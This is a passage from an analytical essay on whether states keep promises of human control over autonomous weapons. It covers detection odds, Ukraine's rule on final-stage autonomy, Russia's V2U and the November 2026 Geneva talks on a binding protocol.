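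An exemption can make cheating harder to spot. If a state may legally own autonomous weapons for one purpose, an inspector who finds some learns very little about whether it is cheating. Suppose the exemption cuts the chance of detection from 5 to 2 per cent. The limit then falls from 4.5 to 1.8. Breaking what remains of the promise would gain the state 3.5, which is above the new limit, so the state breaks it and the exemption has made things worse.

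Much therefore depends on whether others can tell exempt weapons from forbidden ones. A gun that is fixed to a warship and fires only at objects approaching at high speed isn't much use for attacking lorries, so exempting it seems sensible. The American directive already treats such weapons more leniently. Interceptor drones are a harder case because engineers might adapt some to attack vehicles.

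An exemption for deep strikes under jamming would probably leave the promise with little effect. The same drone could search a supply road or a town, and its owner would decide whether there was enough jamming to justify letting it choose its own targets. An army at the front could claim there was enough almost every day. The exemption would also cover one of the few missions where a ban on full autonomy would put an army at a disadvantage, so the army would mostly be promising to do what it would have done anyway.

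### Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine is one of the hardest tests so far of a commitment to human control. Its army is short of soldiers, Russia jams its drones constantly, and a state fighting for survival has little reason to care about distant penalties. Even so, its rule against full autonomy at the final stage of an attack was still in force in June, according to Small Wars Journal. In October, Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) reported that Ukrainian soldiers say humans still make the decision to attack, even as both sides use more drones that can find and follow a target on their own.

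It's hard to verify that crews always obey a rule requiring human control. An opinion article in The Straits Times, *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), says Ukraine reportedly used Hornet drones in June to hit supply routes around Mariupol "without human intervention". If no person chose the targets, crews broke the rule on a large scale. But the description would also fit a drone that steers itself to a lorry someone has marked.

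The combat test near Bakhmut is better evidence of a breach, or at least of an exception. Kokhanovskyy, the manufacturer, said of the drones, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) quotes this in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* to argue for new law. It isn't clear whether the rule already applied in 2024. Either way, the public learned of the test only because Kokhanovskyy talked about it two years later. This suggests the chance of detecting a small violation is low, even in a war that journalists and two intelligence services watch closely.

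If the rule has mostly held, there are at least two possible reasons. Ukraine depends on foreign weapons, money and intelligence, so a scandal could do it serious harm, and a large *L* can outweigh a small *q*. Or the gain may be modest, because the software makes too many mistakes and pilots with cables or terminal guidance already do well. Public evidence isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. If the second is right, the promise is holding partly because there has been little incentive to break it, and it might weaken as the software improves.

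The rule is also a domestic policy rather than a promise to Russia, so Ukraine could change it without breaking any treaty. Even so, Ukraine was among the states that supported or were willing to accept a new international protocol in November, according to Bot Mutiny. That counts for more than the same position from a country at peace, because the restriction would affect Ukraine immediately.

Russia's use of the V2U is weaker evidence about cheating, because it broke no specific international rule, though the ordinary laws of war still applied. It is better evidence that Russia expects some benefit from full autonomy and is willing to use it without much concern for how others react. It also gives Ukraine a reason to drop its own rule, since Russia isn't showing the same restraint.

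### Geneva, November 2026

The main talks on a binding promise take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

A senior diplomat told Reuters before the conference that the American position had hardened during 2026. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that Washington preferred guidelines to a treaty because it held that international humanitarian law already governs how states fight. Russia, India and Turkey supported this view. The United States also made formal diplomatic approaches to at least six countries about the text that experts were drafting in September. Later that month, UNN reported that the draft rules no longer required a person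 to check the target before a strike, which is nearly all that a promise of human control is meant to guarantee.

Other states wanted to move quickly. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol the same year. Løvold (2026) describes the proposal in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, part of a newsletter published by the advocacy group Lex International. A Peruvian ambassador then suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

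Halfway through the CCW conference that opened on 16 November, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 States in support of a legally binding instrument, more than three quarters of the convention's membership if all of them belong to it. But Russia had blocked the agenda on the first day, and its delegates reportedly said they had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), at about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, during the last night, states were considering whether to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

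The final text asks states to develop an instrument by consensus over the next two years but does not settle whether it will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026), while campaigners called it watered down. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, told AFP that the process should work out which weapons humanitarian law already forbids and which ones states could regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

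Diplomats quoted by the Guardian accused Russia of deliberate filibustering but said the Americans had been looking for wording everyone could accept. The United States said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that week, but it wouldn't accept a binding treaty and had proposed taking five years to settle a mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, replied that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

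Accounts of the other military powers' positions are hard to reconcile. Bot Mutiny's summary lists European and NATO states, China and Iran among those that supported or were willing to accept a new protocol. But it also says that Britain, France, Germany, Turkey, Japan and South Korea resisted a binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. Some of these governments may have accepted further talks without wanting a binding result. China's openness is also hard to interpret, because the ban it backed in 2018 would have restricted little.

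States that can build autonomous weapons seem to want to keep them. ABC News says that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop them, and The New Indian Express says that countries with the technology don't want to be restricted. If so, their governments seem to believe the gain is large, though they could be wrong. A government could also refuse limits because it expects rivals to cheat, won't let inspectors see its software, or wants to protect its missile defences. We can't tell which of these reasons matters most from the official explanation, which is that existing law is enough.

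Most of the 163 votes in favour are also weak evidence of whether a state would keep its word under pressure, because a country with no autonomous weapons and no enemy on its border gives up almost nothing by promising human control. Such a country benefits if stronger countries make the same promise.

Løvold argues that supporters of a treaty will now have to pursue it in a forum outside the CCW, where Russia and the United States couldn't veto it. Such a treaty might hold well, because states strongly tempted to cheat could stay out. It would still make full autonomy less respectable and could discourage members from selling parts for autonomous weapons. But any members bordering Russia would have to face weapons like the V2U without matching them, and might leave for the same reason they left the mine treaty.
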